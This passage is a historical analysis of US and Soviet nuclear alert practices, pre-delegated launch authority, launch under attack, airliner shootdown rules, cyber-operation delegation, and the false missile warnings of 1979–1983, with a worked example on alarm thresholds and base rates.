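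Sagan also argued that leaders often do not know what measures an alert triggers. In 1962 SAC was fitting nuclear warheads to missiles at Vandenberg, a test base in California. According to lecture notes from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), which draw on his work, crews there fired an unarmed test missile on 26 October without the knowledge of senior leaders. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads might have taken the launch for a nuclear attack. The next day an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace. In his later book *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan reports that the American fighters sent from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear missiles, because crews had armed them that way when the alert level rose. Kennedy had approved the alert, but few presidents would think to ask how it changed the weapons on interceptors in Alaska.

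None of these alerts led to war. Norris thinks it helped that the Cuban crisis came early, before the two sides' forces were as tightly coupled as they later became. He suggests that in a later crisis, prudent steps on each side might have set off a cascade. That is plausible but hard to test, because neither side went to so high an alert level again.

Defenders of alerts reply that readiness gives leaders time. LeMay argued in 1962 that his measures would warn the Soviet Union and leave the president "maximum flexibility" in deciding what to do next. A president whose bombers are likely to survive a first strike is under less pressure to use them early. Ford, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, likewise argues that governments should concentrate on giving leaders more effective decision time in a nuclear crisis and worry less about whether to take weapons off alert. Alert measures can also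 be small. In a secret alert in October 1969, American planners stopped training flights to make more aircraft ready, without changing the DEFCON. They intended to continue only until Soviet intelligence had noticed. The alert ended without incident, but it failed to win the help over Vietnam that Nixon wanted from Moscow.

Leaders can also reverse such steps. On 21 November 1962, the day SAC left DEFCON 2, the Soviet Union announced that its missile forces were returning to normal training. This argument is convincing for measures that an adversary cannot see or is unlikely to mistake for an attack, such as recalling staff and testing communications. It is weaker for arming and dispersing bombers, because a government can order them home but cannot control what the other side does in the meantime, particularly if a false missile warning arrives while both are on alert.

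## Advance authority to act: nuclear weapons, air defence and cyber operations

The fighters that took off from Alaska in October 1962 carried nuclear missiles because the alert level had risen, but permission to fire them came from an authorization President Eisenhower had signed on 18 April 1956. It let air defence commanders use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft in certain emergencies without asking him again. Eisenhower soon extended this pre-delegation to attacks at sea, battles abroad and retaliation against the Soviet Union.

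A panel of scientists led by MIT president James Killian had recommended the first step in February 1955. It wanted defenders to engage Soviet bombers as far from their targets as possible, and doubted that they could get the US president's permission in the short, hectic period after radar detected the bombers, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). The panel expected the weapons to do little harm on the ground, because they were small and would explode at high altitude. By 1961 air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

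The authorization was supposed to be secret, but General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defence, described it to a magazine in September 1957. He said that if a hostile aircraft came in, he could use any weapon he had "without reference to anybody". Few people reacted until the *New York Times* reported the remark a year later. The Pentagon then tightened its rules on discussing the subject.

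### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorization. It added responses to attacks on the United States from the sea and to attacks on American forces abroad, as well as retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. James Lay, executive secretary of the president's National Security Council, explained in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* (1958) that the authorization was not to take effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions and the State Department and the president had agreed to them. Drafting the instructions took two and a half years.

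Part of the delay came from the State Department. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil or expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else, according to Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. The two departments settled on a rule requiring commanders defending forces abroad to respect any agreement with the host country.

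Eisenhower himself worried more about small incidents. *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarises a February 1957 draft that already ruled out using nuclear weapons against minor attacks or to defend minor forces. But at a meeting on 19 December 1958, Eisenhower asked what would happen if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes at an aircraft carrier, and whether the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his ships. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that he also brought up the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937. He did not want a commander to treat such an incident as a major attack on the fleet. Donald Quarles, his deputy defence secretary, answered that the paper set out only principles and that the president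 would approve each commander's instructions separately.

Defining an attack was difficult. The draft that Lay reviewed required a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or to major American forces, yet one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a big American port under water. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked what would happen if a Middle Eastern country's aircraft attacked an American ship. He also noticed that commanders could strike every part of an attacking force, including parts inside the Soviet bloc. With long-range weapons, defending a fleet this way could be hard to tell from retaliating against a country.

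In about December 1959, the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared the final instructions for the heads of SAC and the European and Atlantic commands. The paper for SAC, which survives in part as the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, let SAC's commander act only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. He had to make sure he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he lost it as soon as he could reach the president again. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, he needed confirmation by an approved procedure that the attack had taken place.

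A conventional attack could also have led to nuclear retaliation. Burr points out that if Soviet-led forces had suddenly overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but he believed Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves, and NATO's plans called for using nuclear weapons early.

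### When a commander had to call the president

McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, gave the clearest statement of the conditions in a summary for President Johnson on 23 September 1964, when the instructions were still basically the same. The table is based on that summary, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*.

| Emergency | What the commander could attack | Contact with the president |
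|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from the air or space | Military targets in the air or at sea | Not needed if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | Not needed if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Nuclear attack on the United States has happened | The Soviet Union | He must make every effort |
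| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | He must make every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" |

So an admiral who found a submarine about to launch missiles at New York could have attacked it with a nuclear weapon at once, if a call to Washington would have taken too long. If Soviet aircraft were sinking his carriers in the Norwegian Sea, he would have had to keep trying to reach the president for as long as he could without losing his force. He could then have used nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not against their air bases in Russia.

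Commanders had most freedom where their weapons would explode over the ocean or in the upper atmosphere. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower's belief that the decision was much less serious when only military forces would be hit. Soviet territory was excluded because presidents thought a clash over Berlin was one of the most likely ways for a war to start, and they did not want a local commander's response to turn it automatically into a general nuclear war, according to the National Security Archive. It is uncertain whether Soviet leaders would have respected the distinction between their troops and their territory after nuclear weapons had exploded among those troops.

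### Three presidents and one set of orders

When John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961, Bundy warned him about "decisions-in-advance". He said that a subordinate commander who faced substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that Kennedy still left the predelegation instructions in place, so they were in force during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis.

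Bruce Blair, the missile officer who laid out his launch keys in October 1973 and later became a leading scholar of nuclear command, gives a more complicated account in *Mad Fiction* (2014). He writes that Kennedy's advisers wanted to end pre-delegation, but that Kennedy feared for his standing with the military if he overruled a revered general like Eisenhower. Kennedy was undecided. He signed no new letters but did not revoke the old ones, which in practice left pre-delegation in place. General Thomas Power, who ran SAC during the Cuban crisis, had no doubt that he could send the launch order if he lost contact with Kennedy.

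Kennedy's military leaders did restrict one part of this advance authority during the crisis. They were worried about Soviet bombers in Cuba, and ordered air defence units in Florida to use only high explosive. General John Gerhart, the head of NORAD, thought it "imperative to use weapons with maximum kill capability" and asked the Joint Chiefs whether the order overrode the authority he already had. They confirmed that it did, unless events elsewhere indicated a wider attack. Gerhart also pointed out that most units with Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missiles had no high-explosive warheads. A general in the Pentagon's war room checked and learned that 34 sites around the country had two each. The Army gave the battalion it sent to Miami 72 missiles with conventional warheads. If Washington had forbidden commanders elsewhere to use nuclear weapons, they would have had little else to fire, because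 years of planning had assumed they would have advance authority to use them.

In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told colleagues that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest". He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide how to respond. Fourteen months later he nevertheless recommended that Johnson renew the instructions, which Johnson did on 26 March 1964.

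That September the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater, made pre-delegation an election issue. Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy advised him to correct the statement because it was inaccurate and left him open "to the charge of deception", but Johnson did not correct it.

The instructions had a more serious fault, which Johnson's advisers dealt with only in October 1968. If the president was dead or missing after an attack, commanders were to carry out a nearly automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever of the two was responsible. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) explains that the new version allowed commanders to make a limited response against the country that had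 attacked, and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told Johnson that the old arrangement "was dangerous", and the Joint Chiefs agreed unanimously. The war plan had already allowed presidents to spare China for several years, but nobody had made the matching change to the orders for when the president was dead or missing.

### How far down the authority went

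Eisenhower wanted few people to hold advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The 1957 authorization allowed it to be delegated to commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. By December 1958 he was insisting that even the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe should not receive it without his specific approval. He had remarked in June that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that a need for speed might require more delegation.

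Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War in 1971, had earlier studied nuclear command for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. In WhoWhatWhy's *Daniel Ellsberg on Nuclear War* (2017), he recalls that in the Pacific, by contrast, the senior commanders to whom Eisenhower had delegated authority passed it on to their subordinates. Like Eisenhower, they delegated because an attack might kill them or cut their communications.

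At Kunsan in South Korea, Ellsberg met a major in charge of 12 aircraft, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb. The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977) reports Ellsberg's statement that this officer felt able to order them into action. In Fresh Air's *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War And Assesses The Current* (2017), Ellsberg says that if the officer thought the base was in danger, he would send the aircraft up to circle at a meeting point. The pilots were supposed to come back unless they received an order to attack. Ellsberg asked what they would do if they heard nothing, since the silence might mean their base had been destroyed. The officer thought most of them would return, but added that if one pilot went ahead, the rest might as well follow.

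Ellsberg says he reported this to Bundy, who was shocked, and that Kennedy did nothing to stop it. The evidence is mostly his own testimony, because a storm scattered the dump where his brother had hidden his copies of nuclear papers. He was publicly describing Eisenhower's delegation in 1977, and documents the government released two decades later proved him right on that important point. Those documents do not show that anyone formally authorised a major in Korea to start a nuclear attack. The officer's belief that he could is still alarming, because a president's limits on delegation have little effect if people at the bases do not know of them. By 1968 the Pentagon at least had written rules for passing on a top commander's "personal authority" if he was unavailable.

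### Deterring a strike on the leadership

If nobody but the president could order retaliation, an enemy might try to win a nuclear war by killing one person. The argument for pre-delegation as a deterrent has six premises:

1. A surprise attack could kill the president and the successors, or cut them off, before any of them gave an order.
2. If nobody else had authority to retaliate, the surviving forces would do nothing.
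3. An enemy who expected this would be more tempted to attack the leadership.
4. Commanders with advance authority could still retaliate effectively after such an attack.
5. The enemy knows or suspects that they have this authority.
6. The commanders would not use it in any other circumstances.

Blair's evidence supports the first premise. Secret American studies all found that a small number of Soviet weapons could destroy the political and military leadership and its means of sending launch orders. A missile from a submarine off the coast might have taken only six minutes to arrive. Ellsberg is alarmed about Kunsan, but he accepts the second and third premises and calls some delegation "almost essential" because a single bomb on Washington would otherwise paralyse retaliation.

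The fifth premise is doubtful, because the United States worked hard to hide its arrangements. Eisenhower let only a handful of people read the instructions, and Johnson denied that they existed. A secret order can make retaliation more likely, but it deters an enemy only if the enemy guesses that it exists. Soviet planners may well have guessed, especially after General Partridge's interview, though he had spoken only about air defence.

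Blair disputes the fourth premise. A general with advance authority would have had to send the launch order through a communications system that the attack had just wrecked. He argues that military planners on both sides came to doubt that they could retaliate by any method, and so preferred to strike first in a crisis, while their leaders and communications were intact. If he is right, pre-delegation did not provide the reassurance that was supposed to make waiting safe.

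The sixth premise is about control. Feaver (2017), a political scientist who testified to the Senate on nuclear command, describes an "always/never dilemma", in which the weapons must always be usable when a legitimate leader orders it, even after a surprise attack, but nobody must ever use them by accident or without authority. Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. Pre-delegation makes retaliation more certain, but it also means that a broken cable and a misleading report could together leave the decision to a general. Feaver warns that any repair to the system may have side effects that emerge only after thorough exercises. However, no exercise can fully reproduce the situation of a commander who believes that Washington has been destroyed.

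Suppose that a mistaken launch would be as bad as the war pre-delegation might prevent, and that pre-delegation lowers the yearly chance of a strike on the leadership from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. It then makes the world safer only if it adds less than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance that a commander launches by mistake. Nobody knows how much pre-delegation changes either risk. Blair thinks the United States came closer than people realised to launching a nuclear strike directed by General Power in 1962. But Eisenhower trusted his commanders not to exceed their instructions, and no American commander ever used the authority.

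Making it harder to eliminate every lawful successor would also meet the first premise, without giving generals more power. The Carter and Reagan administrations developed elaborate plans for keeping the government functioning after an attack. Burr notes that it is not publicly known whether these plans replaced pre-delegation or whether some pre-delegation survives.

### Launch under attack and Perimeter

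Launch under attack addresses the same fear but leaves the decision with the president, who must make it before enemy warheads arrive. Satellites and radars detect the missiles, officers assess the warning and call the president, and an aide presents attack options that planners have already prepared. The president chooses one and confirms his or her identity with a code. A command centre then sends the launch order to the crews as an Emergency Action Message. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025) lists launch under attack and launch on warning separately, but writers often use the two terms for the same practice.

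A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. Blair wrote in 2014 that crews could fire land-based missiles within two minutes of an order and submarine-based missiles within twelve. Once the attack had been detected and assessed, the president might have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. If a submarine fired from close to the coast, the warheads could arrive before anyone had told the president.

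Under launch under attack, the president formally delegates no authority. But General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said planners had arranged the procedure to "drive the president invariably" towards launching before the first warhead landed. They had made early launch so important to destroying the main Soviet targets that waiting was hardly an option. Pre-delegation at least allows a president to wait for proof of an attack, because someone else can retaliate if the president dies. Launch under attack keeps the decision with a civilian, but that civilian has to rely on sensors that have given false warnings.

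The Soviet Union generally rejected pre-delegation, which Blair describes as anathema to a highly centralised political culture. It dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter, also known as the "dead hand", which came into service in the mid-1980s. Blair describes Perimeter as automated retaliation, but Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, described it as less automatic. In his account, leaders had to switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the General Staff had failed, a few duty officers in a bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the missile forces.

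By Yarynich's account, Perimeter checked automatically whether the conditions were met, and if they were, authority passed to the duty officers. Its defenders argue that it made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real. But Moscow kept it secret, and Western newspapers did not describe it until 1993, so it can have done little during the Cold War to deter an American attack on the Soviet leadership.

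The Soviet record in Cuba is less clear. Ellsberg says that on 22 October 1962, before Kennedy's speech, Moscow delegated authority over nuclear weapons to its local commanders. Soviet leaders discussed this, but the order they sent to their commander in Cuba that night told him to prepare for combat without the nuclear weapons. The submarines nearby also carried nuclear torpedoes, and a crew that was out of contact could have started a nuclear war whatever Moscow had authorised. In Ellsberg's account, the captain of one submarine and his second in command wanted to fire theirs on 27 October, when American ships were dropping practice depth charges on them, but a more senior officer who happened to be aboard refused.

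### Hijacked airliners

On 11 September 2001, American air defenders had no advance authority to shoot down a passenger aircraft. The order had to come from the president or the defence secretary. Vice President Dick Cheney passed on an authorization from a bunker under the White House some time after 10.10 that morning, and it reached the regional air defence centre at 10.31. Officers there did not relay it to the fighter pilots, partly because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out.

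Pre-delegation would have saved those 20 minutes, but it would not have stopped any of the four hijacked aircraft, because the military learned of the hijackings too late to intercept them. It had nine minutes' warning of the first hijacking and no useful warning of the others. The last aircraft, United Airlines Flight 93, crashed in Pennsylvania at 10.03, four minutes before the air defence centre learned that it had been hijacked.

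Later that month President George W. Bush authorised two Air Force generals, one in Florida and one in Alaska, to order the destruction of an airliner that threatened a city if there was no time to reach their superiors. As in Eisenhower's instructions, the authority went to named senior officers as a last resort. The target was harder to judge than a Soviet bomber crossing the Arctic, because an airliner could be full of American passengers and may have stopped answering its radio only because the radio is broken. No American commander has used the authority against an airliner, so there is no way to tell how well it would work.

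Germany tried to settle by statute when its air force could shoot down an aircraft. In January 2003 a man stole a motor glider, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into a tower. Parliament then passed the Aviation Security Act, in force from January 2005. It allowed the air force, on the defence minister's order, to shoot down an aircraft that someone evidently meant to use against people's lives, if nothing else could avert the danger.

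The Federal Constitutional Court struck this power down on 15 February 2006. It held that a state treats innocent passengers as objects, and violates their human dignity and right to life, if it kills them to save people on the ground. It rejected the argument that the passengers would die anyway, partly because a ministry cannot know within a few minutes what is happening in a cabin. Information passes through several people, and the situation may change before it arrives. The court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an aircraft with only attackers aboard, but ruled that the constitution at the time did not permit the armed forces to use military weapons for this purpose.

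The court later relaxed its view of when the armed forces could help in a catastrophe at home. In March 2013, however, it ruled that the whole federal cabinet had to decide on such a deployment, even in an emergency. Parliament had wanted to let the defence minister act alone when the cabinet could not meet in time. The judges recognised that their reading might leave a gap in protection, but held that only a constitutional amendment could close it. Germany thus accepted a slower decision because its constitution gave the power to the cabinet as a whole. The 2006 ruling, by contrast, barred the state from authorising the killing of innocent passengers at all, no matter how quickly its leaders could decide.

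### Cyber operations

Delegation in cyber operations is mainly a way to avoid weeks of consultation. In 2012 President Barack Obama signed a directive that required officials from several departments to review significant offensive operations, and the president to approve those likely to have serious consequences. When US Cyber Command wanted to disrupt Islamic State propaganda on servers in several countries in 2016, officials argued for weeks over whether to warn those countries' governments. Delay can cause such an operation to fail, because the target may change a password or repair the flaw that lets the attackers in.

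In August 2018 President Donald Trump replaced Obama's directive with a classified order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. According to the Pentagon's general counsel, it allows the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military cyber operations. The secretary could approve operations within those limits without taking each one to the White House. As under the nuclear instructions of 1959, the authority applied only within stated conditions, but the secretary did not have to wait for an attack or a breakdown in communications to use it.

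Cyber Command used the new freedom quickly. On the day of the congressional elections in November 2018, it cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg that had spread propaganda during the 2016 election. General Paul Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, told senators in March 2021 that it had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election from foreign interference.

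These examples fit the view of officials who said the order had made operations faster and more frequent. They do not show how much faster, because the government has not published comparable figures for the years before 2018. Part of the increase would probably have happened under the old approval rules, because other things changed at almost the same time. Cyber Command became a full combatant command in May 2018, and its 133 teams reached full strength that month. In August, Congress passed a law that treated secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which removed some legal doubts.

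## False alarms and the threshold for acting

Eisenhower's instructions set out what a commander could do after an attack, but the commander might have had only a few radar reports and a dead telephone line to judge whether one had happened. Anyone who responds to a warning, or writes a rule for others to follow, has to decide how likely a danger must be to justify a response.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. If it is real, responding brings a net benefit *B* compared with doing nothing. If it is not, responding costs *F*. On average, responding gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*F*, so it is worthwhile when

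*pB* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *B*).

A response that would do as much harm in a false alarm as good in a real emergency is justified only if the probability of a real emergency is above 50%. If the good would be nine times the harm, the threshold falls to 10%.

### A rare danger and a good detector

Suppose a danger is present in one of every 1,000 checks a detector makes. The detector catches 95% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of the checks where there is no danger. The table shows the expected results of 100,000 checks.

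| What the detectors do | Real dangers | Harmless cases | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| The first fires | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| A second, independent one also fires | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| The first fires but the second stays silent | 5 | 989 | 0.5% |

More than nine in ten first alarms are false, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of harmless cases, because harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones. The same arithmetic applies to tests for a rare dangerous ability in AI models.

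A drastic response with *F* = 1 and *B* = 9 has a threshold of 10%, so it is justified only after the second alarm. A mild, reversible response with *F* = 0.1 and *B* = 3 has a threshold of about 3%, so it is justified after the first.

The starting probability matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If a political crisis makes the danger ten times as likely, a single alarm raises the probability to 49%, which is above the threshold for the drastic response. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Scott Sagan argued that officers might have launched bombers, or done worse, if the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 had arrived during serious tension with Moscow.

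### The American warnings of 1979 and 1980

American satellites detected the heat of missile engines, and radars tracked the missiles. NORAD analysed the readings and sent its results to SAC, the Pentagon's command centre and a backup centre in Maryland. When a reading was ambiguous, duty officers at the four command posts held a conference call, which they could raise to a higher level if the threat persisted. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the calls held from January 1979 to June 1980.

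| Type of conference | Who joined | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

Duty officers thus held about seven conferences a day. Two of the four threat assessments had causes outside the computers. On 3 October 1979 a falling rocket body registered on radar as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, took the call at four in the morning. It made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 14 March 1980 Soviet forces fired real missiles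 for training, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the call ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

The other two were more serious. On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. A simulated attack for testing NORAD's computers had somehow entered the live system. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

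Officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw within a minute that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found none of the more than 200 submarine missiles shown on NORAD's screen. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo enclosing the defence secretary's report to President Carter, says officers rejected the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD's assessment took eight minutes.

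Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recalled that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this story to 9 November. But Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts that day's alarm shortly before nine in the morning, so Gates may have confused two incidents.

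NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) uses declassified records to reconstruct what followed.

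At 2.25 in the morning on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. At 2.31 SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2.37 the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

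Every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater explain that the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the incident lasted 33 minutes. At 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. The senators describe this step as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, since officers could have ended the incident much earlier. The higher level also set off further measures, including the takeoff of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which stayed in the air for several hours.

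On 6 June the fault came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The officers closed their conference after four minutes, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false reading.

### Five missiles in September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

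Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that monitored the satellites. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Peace Magazine, 2000) says he took less than five minutes to decide the alarm was false. His crew had checked the equipment and found no fault, but they could not see the launches in the satellite's pictures. The system was new and had given false alarms before. He also reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. By his own account in the Sun Journal, he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and he had to wait about 15 minutes to find out whether he was right.

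Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger. The alarm had apparently already gone automatically to the General Staff, where officers would probably have recognised it as false without his report. If they had believed it, the most they could have done was issue a "preliminary command", which would have opened the channels for a launch order. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false missiles. This is less likely if Podvig's description of the procedure is right, but his description rests mostly on memoirs and interviews because very few Soviet documents are available.

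### What an automatic response would have done

If the United States had retaliated automatically whenever a command post's screen showed a mass attack, it would have started a nuclear war on 9 November 1979. The same rule would have required a launch on 28 May 1980, when 2,020 missiles appeared on Strategic Air Command's screen for six seconds, and again on 3 and 6 June.

A more careful rule that also required satellites to report the launches would have prevented a launch on all four days. But a similar Soviet rule could have triggered a launch in 1983, when satellites mistook sunlit clouds for missiles. Requiring both satellites and radars to detect the missiles would have avoided all these errors. But that rule might have missed a real attack, because missiles fired from nearby submarines could have destroyed radars and command posts early on.

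SAC had something close to an automatic trigger, though only for a mild response. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack, and he did so on both days in June. SAC then changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with readings directly from the sensors before acting.

Retaliation needs far stronger evidence than starting engines. The harm from a false alarm, *F*, would be a nuclear war begun by mistake. The benefit, *B*, is only what a country gains by firing before the enemy's warheads land rather than after, because firing back does not stop those warheads. The Soviet Union had little to gain by this measure. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.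 A government that expects to lose most of its missiles, or the means to send them orders, gains more by firing early and so has a lower threshold.

In 1979, Odom argued against launch under attack, writing that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" (National Security Archive, 2019).

### Alarms with a common cause

The second detector in the worked example raises the probability to 90% only because its errors are independent of the first detector's. If it repeats half of the first detector's false alarms, two alarms raise the probability to only about 15%. If it repeats all of them, the second alarm doesn't raise the probability any further.

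In June 1980, screens at several command posts showed missiles because of one faulty chip. In 1983, all five launch reports came from one satellite, which happened to be lined up with the sun and the missile fields. Anyone who counted each screen or each launch report as separate evidence would have been far too confident that an attack was under way.

The chip produced different numbers on different screens, which helped officers see that the numbers were wrong. But the simulated attack of November 1979 was realistic and appeared at several command posts at once, so officers had to check the raw sensor data to find out whether it was real. For this reason American designers used two physical effects, infrared light and radar echoes. A cloud that reflects sunlight does not look like a missile on radar. After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American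 missile fields from a second angle, so that reflected sunlight could not mislead both satellites.

### Repeated and deliberate false alarms

People respond less to an alarm that is often wrong, and this alarm fatigue is partly reasonable. If the detector in the example fires wrongly in 5% of harmless cases instead of 1%, a single alarm raises the probability of danger only to about 2%, and even the mild response is no longer justified.

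In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one of about 30 obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. Podvig says the known unreliability of Soviet equipment was one of the things that reduced the danger of accidental war. But officers who are used to dismissing faulty signals may also dismiss a real one.

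Alarm fatigue can also lead people to overlook a fault that needs repair. NORAD told the senators that its computers and communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these errors before June 1980. When the missiles appeared on 28 May, officers took no action, although NORAD did begin a technical investigation. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser on the Soviet Union, had complained after the November alarm that he was disturbed by the "complacency" about false alerts.

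An adversary can provoke false alarms until the defender stops responding, then attack. He can also watch what the defender does each time, and if the response is automatic and burdensome, he can trigger it whenever he likes. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if someone had first fed stray data into the system. Podvig sees a danger in training officers to expect this trick, because it could seriously affect how they judge an odd reading. Some officers might then mistake a broken chip for the start of a war.

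### Small steps first

Leaders can take minor, reversible steps on weak evidence and keep drastic ones for strong evidence. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's engine starts on these grounds. Bombers would have had very few minutes to escape an attack, and crews who had started their engines could switch them off. Senior leaders would still have had to make many more decisions before a nuclear strike.

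Such steps carry risks. Podvig accepts that starting the engines on 3 June was arguably reversible and did not by itself risk escalation, but he questions repeating it three days later, when everyone knew the system was producing errors. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and begin one of their own. An unnamed official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

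Official verdicts on the incidents also differ. Hart and Goldwater say the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, whereas GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because nobody asked the president to order a launch, but a faulty chip twice led bomber crews to start their engines. On 3 June, according to Forden, missile crews also received preliminary launch warnings. Small steps like these are safest if they end as soon as the evidence turns against the warning and do not commit anyone to the next step.

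### The cost of waiting

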